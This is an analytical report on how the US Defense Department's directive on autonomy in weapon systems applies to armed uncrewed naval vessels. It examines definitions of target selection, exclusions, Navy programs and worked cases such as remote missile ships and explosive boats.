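# Applying DoD Directive 3000.09 to armed uncrewed surface vessels

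## The directive and the vessels it may govern

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's policy on weapons that carry out some part of an attack without step-by-step human control. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It sets standards for the design, testing and use of these weapons. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve some of these weapons before they can be developed or used operationally.

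An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that operates without people aboard, steered either remotely by an operator or by its own software. The US Navy has experimented with such vessels for years, mostly unarmed ones, and has planned others that would carry missiles. The directive covers weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with no separate chapter on ships. Only one of its policy clauses mentions uncrewed vessels, in an exemption for weapons that defend them. Readers therefore have to work out from the directive's general definitions which rules apply to an armed uncrewed vessel.

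### What a directive is and whom it binds

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense uses directives to set policy for the whole department and assign offices to carry it out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, binds the Office of the Secretary, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies, the combatant commands that run operations around the world, and every other organization in the department. It applies from the first design work through purchase and testing to use in combat. For a Navy vessel, it therefore binds the engineers who specify the weapon, the office that buys it and the commander who sends the vessel to sea. It does not bind shipbuilders directly, but the Navy could not field a vessel whose builder had ignored it. The list of organizations also omits the Coast Guard, which in peacetime belongs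 to the Department of Homeland Security.

Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the Secretary of Defense can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior approvals it requires in cases of urgent military need. The law of war binds American forces with or without the directive, which repeats that obligation and requires a legal review of each weapon.

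The directive also does not outlaw any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 version, told reporters on the day of its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### Three classes of weapon system

What the Navy owes under the directive depends chiefly on who chooses the target. The 2023 glossary distinguishes three classes on that basis.

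A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular enemy flotilla. Software may still find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile through its final approach. Officers and engineers commonly describe this arrangement as a human "in the loop", since no attack should go ahead until a person has chosen the target.

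An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system chooses its own targets while a person watches. Its design must let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. If the operator does nothing, the weapon continues the engagement. The 2012 version of the directive called this class "human-supervised", and the arrangement is usually described as having a human "on the loop". Analysts often cite the Phalanx gun on Navy warships, which in its automatic mode detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles because a sailor might not be able to approve each shot in time.

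An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An armed boat sent into a strait with instructions to attack any vessel of a certain type would qualify. The commander chooses the place and the type of vessel, but the software picks the individual ship, and a general type does not count as a specific target group. The directive's definition covers operator-supervised systems as well as those sometimes called "out of the loop". For certain defensive uses, however, supervision can exempt a weapon from the senior approvals.

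The loop phrases are convenient but have caused much confusion. While the department was preparing the 2023 reissue, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which states that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not use it either. For all three classes, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to press a button at any particular moment.

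### The versions of 2012 and 2023

Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official and now a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the original directive (Scharre 2023, biographical note). Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it on November 21, 2012. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense 2012), already had the structure it has today. It set the human-judgment standard, let semi-autonomous weapons and a few defensive or non-lethal autonomous weapons go through ordinary acquisition channels, and required three senior officials to review all other autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

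The department amended that text once, on May 8, 2017, to update organizational titles and references. The amendment's summary describes the changes as administrative. The published record consists of this one amendment and the 2023 reissue, though some press accounts suggest more frequent revision. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, for example, refers to several updates since 2012.

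Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the reissue on January 25, 2023. Carter's original, archived as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current. Horowitz told reporters that the release was driven by a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to a later Breaking Defense article. The department's announcement gave the same reason, along with changes in the department and the world over the decade.

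Horowitz also called the new text "not a major policy change", which is fair for the core definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, compared the two versions and found that the new one kept the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The drafters removed the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. Most of the additions were procedural. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a standing working group to support the senior reviewers, provisions on testing weapons that contain AI, and the five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020.

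The description fits uncrewed vessels less well. The 2023 directive added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also dropped a sentence from the 2012 text limiting what a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may do when it loses communications. These changes attracted little notice in 2023, but they matter a great deal for an uncrewed ship that may be hundreds of miles from its operator.

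### The order for a new version

President Donald Trump ordered another update on June 5, 2026. The order takes up one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad instruction to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, which ran out on September 3, 2026, and required a review of the directive every year after that. (The administration has used "Department of War" as a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, and recent documents mix the two.)

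The memorandum gives no instructions about particular clauses and does not mention the three classes, the senior approvals or the human-judgment standard. The Secretary's update must account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and agree with the memorandum's general policy, which could support quite different texts. One part of the policy directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which a drafter could cite to cut back the approvals. Another part requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A drafter could cite that to tighten the rules for a vessel connected by an unreliable radio link. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on the same 90-day schedule, so some of the resulting policy may never become public.

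Most early attention to the memorandum went to other issues. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) traced it mainly to the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Horowitz, by then out of government, told Freedberg that the passages on dealing with companies would draw the most interest.

In a letter of June 12 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked six questions about the directive and requested answers by June 26 (Gallego 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and who in the department was responsible for limiting civilian harm from these weapons. He also asked whether the department had assessed if an enemy might exploit an autonomous-weapons incident to make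 the United States lose access to allied territory, how it was weighing speed against that kind of manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it. Gallego did not mention ships, but the last question is relevant to armed uncrewed vessels because they are likely to need allied ports on long deployments.

Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to reporters the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defense official said in a statement to the outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that this has always been so when it uses autonomous capabilities. The statement may describe practice accurately, but it is wrong about the directive. The 2023 text has no rule that a human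 must always be in the loop, and it sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. NOTUS, by contrast, understated the directive's scope when it reported that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The 2023 version has provisions on both.

The debate in Congress soon moved from the directive to the annual defense bill, which could turn some of this policy into law. The Senate's draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporated "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive that neither document defines. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into statute and require the department to report incidents to Congress. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, was behind some of these provisions. Mark Kelly of Arizona added one to keep humans in authority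 over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel approved the rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act.

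Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work, but he still favored a law that puts human decision-making at the center of the use of force. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, doubted that any text could keep pace and expected a new policy to be out of date within six months.

Outside Congress, analysts disagreed about how far the definitions should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favored an update over a rewrite, while complaining that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further, proposing to treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, wherever it runs. This would matter at sea because the software that picks a target for an uncrewed vessel may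 run on a destroyer or in a headquarters ashore. Under the CSIS proposal, that software would count as a weapon system even if the vessel only carried the missile.

### Which text is in force

The September deadline appears to have passed without a new directive. On July 24 Tan still described the update as pending. As of August 13, 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's public list of its directives, showed 3000.09 with its date of January 25, 2023 and no later change. That was three weeks before the deadline, so the list doesn't show whether a new directive was issued afterwards. But no news report of a replacement had surfaced by early December, and senators and defense reporters were watching closely enough that they would probably have noticed one.

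On the public evidence, the January 2023 version of the directive is still in force in December 2026. A revision may have been issued without being published, but it is more likely that the revision is late, since the memorandum gives no one outside the government a right to enforce its deadlines.

### The vessels

The Navy has changed its plans for uncrewed vessels in successive budgets, so any description of those plans is accurate only as of its date. The vessels vary widely in size and in how close they have come to carrying weapons in service.

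The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however they navigate. It therefore does not cover Sea Hunter, which has no weapons but is autonomous in the everyday sense because its software can hold a course and avoid other ships. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency christened the 132-foot trimaran in 2016 to show that an uncrewed ship could follow a submarine for weeks. A sister ship, Seahawk, joined it in 2021, and the Navy sent both across the Pacific in 2023 for experiments with the fleet.

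The four Overlord test ships are larger. Under the Ghost Fleet Overlord program, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office converted two commercial supply ships, Ranger and Nomad, to make long passages with little human help. The Navy took them over in 2022 and later added Mariner and Vanguard. The ships' open decks have room for containers of equipment, and Ranger launched an SM-6 missile from one of these containers in a 2021 trial.

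The Navy planned to build on that experiment with a warship, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel. It would have been 200 to 300 feet long, displaced 1,000 to 2,000 tons, and carried anti-ship and land-attack missiles in vertical launch tubes. The Navy intended it as a remote magazine vessel, an uncrewed ship that fires its missiles on command from a crewed ship or a shore station. Six companies began design studies in 2020. The Navy then postponed the first purchase more than once, and by 2025 it had ordered none and was turning to a simpler design.

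That design was the Modular Attack Surface Craft, for which the Navy invited proposals in July 2025. Instead of built-in launch tubes, the craft would have deck space for standard shipping containers. The basic version would carry two forty-foot containers, a larger version four, and the smallest a single twenty-foot container. The containers could hold missiles, sensors or cargo, so despite its name, the craft would be armed only when loaded with weapons. In mid-2025 the Navy was still choosing prototypes.

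Small boats are cheaper and easier to arm. The 24-foot Corsair, from the Texas company Saronic, can carry about 1,000 pounds of payload. The Navy has also bought the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, which is mainly for scouting. In a 2023 exercise in the Middle East, a Navy task force launched small guided munitions from a T-38 Devil Ray speedboat. Ukraine has attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet with another type, a boat full of explosives that is itself the munition.

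Responsibility for such craft may soon shift. Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress grants it, the 2023 directive will apply to the new headquarters as it does to every other combatant command, and its commander will have to use each weapon in keeping with that weapon's design, testing and approval.

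## When an uncrewed vessel comes under the directive

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to an uncrewed vessel only if the vessel is part of a weapon system. Its opening clauses cover non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so a weapon does not have to explode or strike anything to count. Of the seven exclusions that follow, the most important for the Navy is unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous".

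In that phrase, "autonomous" refers to steering, so the directive does not cover a ship like Sea Hunter, however well it navigates. The drafters made this plainer in 2023 by changing "manned and unmanned platforms" to "armed platforms" in the statement of purpose. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads this change as confirming that the directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

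### Putting a weapon aboard

The exclusion for unarmed platforms no longer applies once the Navy installs a weapon, even if a sailor ashore always steers the vessel. The directive's statement of purpose expressly includes remotely operated armed platforms. Human Rights Watch classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapon systems. The directive's definition of such systems supports that reading, since a gun that fires only where a remote sailor aims it attacks only targets an operator has selected.

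Tan says Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. The jet skis would come under the directive well before then, because a jet ski with a weapon is an armed platform even if a person chooses its targets.

The glossary does not define "armed", and the Modular Attack Surface Craft's containers may hold missiles one month and cargo the next. Read literally, the exclusion for unarmed platforms would move the craft in and out of the directive with each change of container. The design rules cannot work that way because they have to apply before anyone loads a missile. It makes more sense to treat the bare hull as outside the directive and to apply the directive to the combination of hull, missile container and control software from the time engineers start to design it. The directive also covers testing, so a launch like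 Ranger's in 2021 would have to meet its general rules today, even though an experiment does not count as fielding.

Program offices that are unsure whether a system needs the senior review can consult the working group that the 2023 version created, which Horowitz described to DefenseScoop (2023) as a clearing house for developers. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that the department could not comment on that process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore have no published rulings on vessels and must work from the directive's text.

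### What counts as the weapon system

The directive is hardest to apply when the sensor, the fire control and the missile are on different ships. Its glossary does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the DoD Dictionary. According to the preface of the *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), its definitions are approved terminology for the whole department. NIST's glossary page *Weapons System* reproduces the Dictionary's wording, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel, and means of delivery and deployment", where applicable, that are "required for self-sufficiency".

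NIST's wording may differ from the newest edition of the Dictionary, which the Department of Defense dates to December 2025. The directive does not name an edition, so a change to the Dictionary entry could alter the directive's scope without anyone amending the directive.

Suppose an uncrewed vessel carries anti-ship missiles, a drone overhead finds an enemy frigate, and a destroyer fifty miles away computes the shot and sends the command to fire. The missile is a weapon, but it cannot find the frigate or launch itself. The vessel supplies a launcher and a means of delivery but cannot aim. The missile and vessel are self-sufficient only when combined with the drone, the destroyer's fire-control computer, the radio link and the sailors who run them, so under the Dictionary's wording the weapon system includes all of these.

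Other clauses of the directive fit this reading. Before formal development, the senior reviewers must examine how a system's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. In the example, that logic runs on the destroyer, so a review of only the missile and the hull would miss it. The exemptions for defensive weapons mention "networked defense", so the drafters knew that a weapon might be some distance from what it protects. Scharre's example of a supervised autonomous weapon that the Pentagon might put on an uncrewed vehicle is Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles.

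The directive includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", so it covers a single missile that can choose which ship to attack, whatever launched it. This is compatible with the broader reading because a missile can be a weapon system by itself and also a component of a larger one, so the Navy has to check both the missile and the larger system. A missile that can only home on a designated ship is still part of an autonomous weapon system if software on the destroyer designated the ship and fired without an operator. A captain's order to launch does not make a missile semi-autonomous if the missile then searches for its own target.

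It is less clear where the chain ends. A satellite may have detected the frigate first, but the shot may not have required it. Software that handles data for a whole fleet may serve hundreds of weapons, and the Dictionary has no rule for assigning it to any one of them. The Dictionary's entries are general military terms, and the Department of Defense acknowledged in the 2021 edition that such terms "may not be optimal for policy developers".

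### The proposal to redefine the chain

In a July 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande proposed counting targeting software as a weapon system. They distinguish autonomy on a platform, such as a drone's ability to navigate by itself, from "orchestration" software, which assigns tasks to many platforms. They think the existing definition already depends on the human's role rather than the hardware, but that people still read it as describing the drone or the munition. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

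The test is functional, but it applies only to a weapon system, which the DoD Dictionary says must include at least one weapon. Targeting software with no weapon attached is therefore not a weapon system, and one of the directive's seven exclusions also removes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Once the Navy connects the software to missiles on an uncrewed vessel, however, the software becomes related equipment, and thus part of a weapon system. If it then selects and attacks ships without an operator, the combination already meets the current definition of an autonomous weapon system, so the definition needs no amendment to cover that case.

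The proposal would matter more for software that the Pentagon buys separately from any weapon. One office may buy the software, another the missiles and a third the hull. The software office can plausibly argue that its product does not fire weapons, while the other two can argue that theirs do not select targets. An advantage of the CSIS definition is that it would make the software office accountable for the result.

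The drawback is how broadly Bondar and Mande then apply the directive. They say it would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That goes well beyond their own definition, since a program that sorts satellite images can contribute to a kill without selecting a target. They also say the directive defines "lethal autonomous weapon system". That term comes from international negotiations, which have produced no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive instead defines "autonomous weapon system", which includes non-lethal weapons.

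Bondar and Mande find support for a new definition of a weapon in the June memorandum, partly because it places accountability at every level of command. But the White House used that phrase in a passage on privacy and civil liberties, so it is weak support for changing the definition. Tan also expects networks of connected platforms to make a definition built around the weapon system harder to apply. For ships, though, updating the directive without rewriting it would probably be enough. The Pentagon could settle most naval cases by adding one sentence stating that sensors and software on other platforms are part of the weapon system whenever an engagement depends on them.

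### Steering and targeting

An armed vessel's classification under the directive depends on who selects its targets, and usually not on who steers it. A missile ship that plans its own route for three weeks is semi-autonomous if officers choose every ship it fires on. A boat that a sailor steers by joystick is an autonomous weapon system if its gun finds and shoots at targets on its own. Tan describes an arrangement similar to the missile ship's in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

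The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", so collision-avoidance software does not select targets when it identifies ships to avoid. But the same cameras and recognition software may also be used for targeting. If the software that recognizes a tanker also designates it for the gun, it has selected a target, even if the program office labels it "navigation".

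Navigation can still affect whether a vessel complies. The 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, a limit Scharre identifies as new. A navigation error could carry an uncrewed ship and its missiles out of that area even if the targeting software worked correctly.

### Mines, shells, guided munitions and cyber tools

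Many naval mines would count as autonomous weapon systems if the directive did not exclude them, because a sensor sets off the mine when a suitable ship passes, without an operator's involvement. The directive excludes them with the single word "mines", but does not define the term or mention how mines are laid.

That leaves the status of an uncrewed minelayer uncertain. It carries explosives, so it is not obviously an unarmed platform. A strict reader could argue that the exclusion covers only the mine and that the vessel is still an armed platform under the directive. Even then, it would be hard to call the vessel autonomous in the directive's sense, because its software selects positions on a chart, not targets. A simpler and probably better reading is that the vessel is excluded too, because it is the means of delivery for an excluded weapon. Oddly, software could then decide where to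 mine a strait without any senior review under this directive, while a ship that fired one target-seeking missile at an enemy vessel would generally need that review, though the law of war would apply to both.

The exclusion for mines would not extend to a missile launcher on the same vessel. A mine that releases a homing torpedo is harder to classify, because the torpedo alone may be a guided munition capable of automated target selection. The directive has no rule for which clause prevails in that case.

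The directive also excludes unguided munitions, such as shells and bullets, but probably not the guns that fire them. A gun mount whose software finds boats and fires on them is selecting and engaging targets, even though its shells are unguided. If the exclusion covered the whole gun, it would also exempt the Phalanx, an automated shipboard defense gun.

The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. The exclusion applies to a missile that follows a laser spot if a sailor holds the spot on the target. If software chooses the target and points the laser, nobody is guiding the missile manually and the exclusion should not apply. It also should not cover a torpedo that follows commands sent along a wire for most of its run and then homes with its own sonar.

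The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so a boat that could attack only by breaking into enemy networks would fall under other policies. Jamming can be a form of non-kinetic force, which the directive covers. Equipment that both jams a radar and feeds false data into its network would be only partly covered. The Navy must still protect an armed vessel from cyber intrusion, because the directive sets cybersecurity requirements for every weapon system it covers.

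### Boats that are themselves the weapon

The directive has rules for platforms and for munitions, but it does not mention a boat full of explosives that rams its target. Such a boat is not an unarmed platform, so it must be either an armed platform or a guided munition.

The boat could be called a munition because the attack destroys it and its hull does the same job as a missile's body. Analysts already call comparable aircraft "loitering munitions." But the glossary's definition of a remotely operated platform includes any surface craft under the active control of someone who is not aboard. A boat can also patrol for hours and return unused, which a missile cannot do.

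The choice changes the outcome in only one of three situations:

| How the boat reaches its target | If it is a guided munition | If it is an armed platform |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steers it until impact | Outside the directive, as manually guided | Covered, semi-autonomous |
| An operator selects the target and the boat steers itself there | Covered, semi-autonomous | Covered, semi-autonomous |
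| Software selects the target | Covered, autonomous | Covered, autonomous |

Treating the boat as a munition fits the purpose of the exclusion better when a person manually controls the whole attack, as with a wire-guided missile. But it would also exempt the boat from the directive's requirements for testing and for protection against hostile takeover. The Navy would be wise to apply those requirements anyway, because the boat is a large bomb that may share a harbor with friendly ships.

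Perhaps few such boats will remain purely manual. CSIS points out that uncrewed vessels depend on a link that jamming or distance can cut, which gives designers a strong reason to let the boat finish an attack by itself. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that Tan describes, worked in roughly this way, with an operator flying the aircraft and giving up control only for the final dive. The directive covers a boat with that feature under either label. Steering the boat into a ship is the attack, so if its navigation software chooses which ship to approach and ram, that software has selected the target.

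The directive expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An explosive boat that waits in a channel for any warship to pass behaves much like a mine, but if it then chases its target, a program office would have a weak argument for exempting it as one.

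## How target selection decides the class

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" by itself "once activated", with no "further intervention" from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The difference is who selects the target ship, since either kind of system may find the ship, follow it and hit it without help.

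### The wording of the two definitions

The phrase "once activated" sets the point after which human intervention counts. A commander's decision to send an armed boat into a strait comes before the boat begins to search, so it is not a "further" intervention. The directive does not define activation. A missile ship might become active when it leaves port, when the crew switches on its fire control or when a missile leaves its tube. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", which suggests that activation applies to individual functions rather than the whole vessel. Which point is chosen rarely changes the class, because a sailor who picks the target after the ship becomes active has made a further intervention, and if the sailor picks it before the missile becomes active, the missile does not select a target.

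"Select and engage" requires both acts, so it does not cover a drone that proposes targets but leaves the shooting to a crew, or a missile that strikes the ship its crew chose. The glossary does not define "engage", but it does define target selection. The Department of Defense's 2012 text defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the 2023 text changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, whereas image-recognition software identifies things constantly. The same glossary lets a semi-autonomous system identify potential targets, so only the words "for engagement" separate that permitted step from target selection.

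The two definitions also use different verbs. An autonomous system "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous system "is intended to" attack only what an operator selected. A missile that can choose its own target meets both definitions if the Navy intends to use it only against ships its crews have chosen. The directive's approval rules resolve the overlap according to how the Navy intends to use the system. Tan reads the capability test similarly, calling a weapon fully autonomous if it is both able and authorized to act alone.

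Relying on intent leaves limited room for evasion because combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its approval. A commander who let a semi-autonomous missile select its own targets would break the policy even if the missile hit the right ship.

The target must also have been "selected by an operator", and an operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The 2012 definition mentioned only a weapon system, so the newer wording more clearly includes a sailor who steers an uncrewed vessel from shore. If an analyst suggests a target and crew members accept the suggestion and enter the target, the crew members have selected it, because they are operators and the analyst is not.

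An operator can select a target without seeing it. Scharre's 2014 essay *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies on radar data, altitude, speed and identification signals, but still decides which aircraft to attack. An officer on a destroyer who picks a ship from a radar display is in much the same position.

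### What software may do without selecting

Suppose an uncrewed vessel's radar detects ten ships. Software tracks and classifies them, then shows three to an officer on a destroyer as probable warships. The officer picks two. Software then works out which to attack first and when to fire, and the missiles guide themselves to the targets. The system is semi-autonomous because the officer selected the targets, even if that took only a few seconds.

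The definition allows software to prioritize "selected targets", so the ranking comes after the human choice. But software that shows an operator only three of ten ships has already narrowed that choice. The operator must keep control of the decision to select, but the definition does not specify how many candidates the operator must see or how much time the operator must have to consider them. An operator who accepts every suggestion therefore still formally selects the targets.

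Gubrud (2015), an advocate of a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls systems of this kind "nearly autonomous". He points out that engineers could easily modify a weapon that needs only a human "Go" to work without one, and he does not consider control meaningful if operators simply approve a machine's decisions. The definitions do not resolve these objections, so any limit on rubber-stamping has to come from the directive's separate standard of appropriate human judgment.

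### A flotilla and a type of ship

The 2012 directive let an operator select a "specific target group" but did not define the term, which Scharre says caused "considerable confusion". The 2023 directive added a definition, which he considers its most significant clarification. The definition covers a particular flotilla but not a type of target. The directive's examples of types are models of tank and aircraft, but the same rule must also exclude "every frigate of this design".

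An officer who selects a flotilla has settled which ships the missiles may hit, because a flotilla consists of certain ships in a certain place. A type, however, is a description that any number of ships may fit, including some that nobody knew were there. Tan suggests that the repeated word "particular" rules out broad categories, but the word can't do that by itself, because the directive also uses it in "particular model of tank or aircraft", which fails the test.

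One practical check, which the directive does not state, is whether the group's members were fixed when the officer chose it. "The four ships now leaving that harbor" is a fixed group, but if the officer chose "any warship that leaves that harbor tonight," software would have to determine which ships belong to it.

The definition does not limit the group's size or spread, or the time between selection and the weapon's arrival. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

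Naval distances are long enough that ships can move far while a missile is in flight. A missile flying at 500 knots needs 24 minutes to reach a flotilla 200 nautical miles away. In that time a ship making 30 knots can travel 12 nautical miles in any direction, so each ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square nautical miles. A merchant ship could also have entered that circle. The officer selected the flotilla, but the ship the missile finds may not be part of it.

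### Missiles that find the target after launch

Some missiles lock on to a target before launch, while others fly to a chosen point and only then switch on the seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The glossary counts lock-on-after-launch missiles and "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker's "acquisition basket" holds no "targets" other than those an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the space in which the seeker can detect and lock on to something when it turns on.

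Scharre explains the rule with an air-to-air missile that locks on after launch. The missile carries no data about the particular enemy aircraft. It flies to a point in space and searches for anything that matches its parameters. It attacks the aircraft the pilot chose only because the pilot has made sure nothing else is there. A missile's class therefore depends partly on what the crew know about the target, when they fire and where they aim, and a missile that cannot tell the selected ship from the one beside it can still be semi-autonomous.

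At sea, the word "targets" in this rule has to include anything the seeker might lock on to. If it meant only lawful targets, a neutral tanker in the basket would not affect whether the crew had followed the rule.

"Maximize" is also weaker than a fixed threshold. In the open ocean, good procedures may make it nearly certain that the seeker will detect only the enemy. In a crowded strait, even the best procedures may leave a substantial chance that it detects a merchant ship first, and a crew that used them would still meet the rule as written. The law of war would still apply, as would the directive's requirement to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. A careful program office would specify the waters and traffic conditions in which its procedures work and rely on the semi-autonomous label only there.

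### Case A: a missile fired at a target the destroyer's crew chose

A remote magazine vessel sails fifty miles from a destroyer. The destroyer's crew picks an enemy frigate and sends the command to fire. The vessel launches a missile, which homes in on the frigate.

This is a semi-autonomous weapon system because a member of the destroyer's crew selected the frigate. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) also treats platforms linked in this way as one weapon system, which makes the destroyer's crew its operators. The system remains semi-autonomous even though nobody is aboard the vessel, its software picks the launch tube, and the missile homes in on the target. Lipton (2023), in the New York Times, described the Harpoon anti-ship missile as having "limited autonomy", Scharre's phrase for homing munitions that refine their own path to a target.

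If software on the destroyer chose the frigate and sent the command by itself, the system would be autonomous, even if an officer could have stopped the shot. If the software only proposed the frigate and an officer accepted the proposal, the system would still be semi-autonomous.

The case is harder if the frigate drops off the radar and a similar contact appears ten minutes later among other ships. Software that matches the new contact to the frigate is tracking a target a person has already selected, which the definition permits. Gubrud would require an accountable person to make that match too, since a wrong match can lead to sinking the wrong ship, just as a wrong selection can. Under the 2023 text, sinking the wrong ship would be an "unintended engagement" but would not make the system autonomous.

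### Case B: missiles that choose among the ships of a flotilla

An officer designates a flotilla of five enemy ships, and an uncrewed vessel fires eight missiles at it. When the missiles arrive, their seekers, rather than the officer, determine which ship each one attacks.

The system is semi-autonomous if the flotilla is a discrete group and the procedures make it likely that the seekers will find only its ships. Scharre reached the same conclusion about the sensor fuzed weapon, an American anti-vehicle weapon. An aircraft releases it over a group of tanks, and it scatters small submunitions that carry infrared sensors. Each submunition fires a charge at a hot object it detects below. The pilot has chosen the group and can judge beforehand whether to attack it, but does not decide which submunition strikes which tank. Scharre writes that the same weapon would be selecting its own targets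 if the pilot released it blindly over an area.

A strict reader could argue that the missiles are autonomous. Target selection includes the identification of "an individual target", and a seeker that settles on the third ship in a line has identified one. The glossary also allows other functions to be automated only if the operator controls "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups". Taken literally, "and" could require the officer to choose both the flotilla and each ship in it.

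That reading would make the reference to groups pointless, because an officer who has chosen every ship does not need to select the flotilla as well. The main definition also uses "or", so the better reading is that an operator may select either one target or a group, and that software may divide the group among the missiles.

The permission covers only the selected flotilla. If the missiles' software lets them attack some other warship when they cannot find the flotilla, they would be selecting their own target. The Navy would then have to treat the system as autonomous, even if it expected this to happen rarely.

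### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The best-known dispute over this kind of weapon concerns Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Gubrud describes a company video in which the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans an approach past the ship's defenses. It does this out of contact with any human decision-maker, though possibly in contact with other missiles.

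At a robotics competition near Miami in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon system, but they did not answer. John Markoff of the New York Times later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud complained that it was still unclear what the missile would have to do to count as fully autonomous.

The missile's class depends on what the crew selects before launch. If the crew picks one ship, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its search, because it is only finding a selected target in a crowd. If the crew picks a particular fleet and leaves the choice of ship to the missile, it is still semi-autonomous, for the reasons in Case B. It would not be semi-autonomous if the crew supplied only an area and a type of ship. A video of the flight could look much the same in all three situations.

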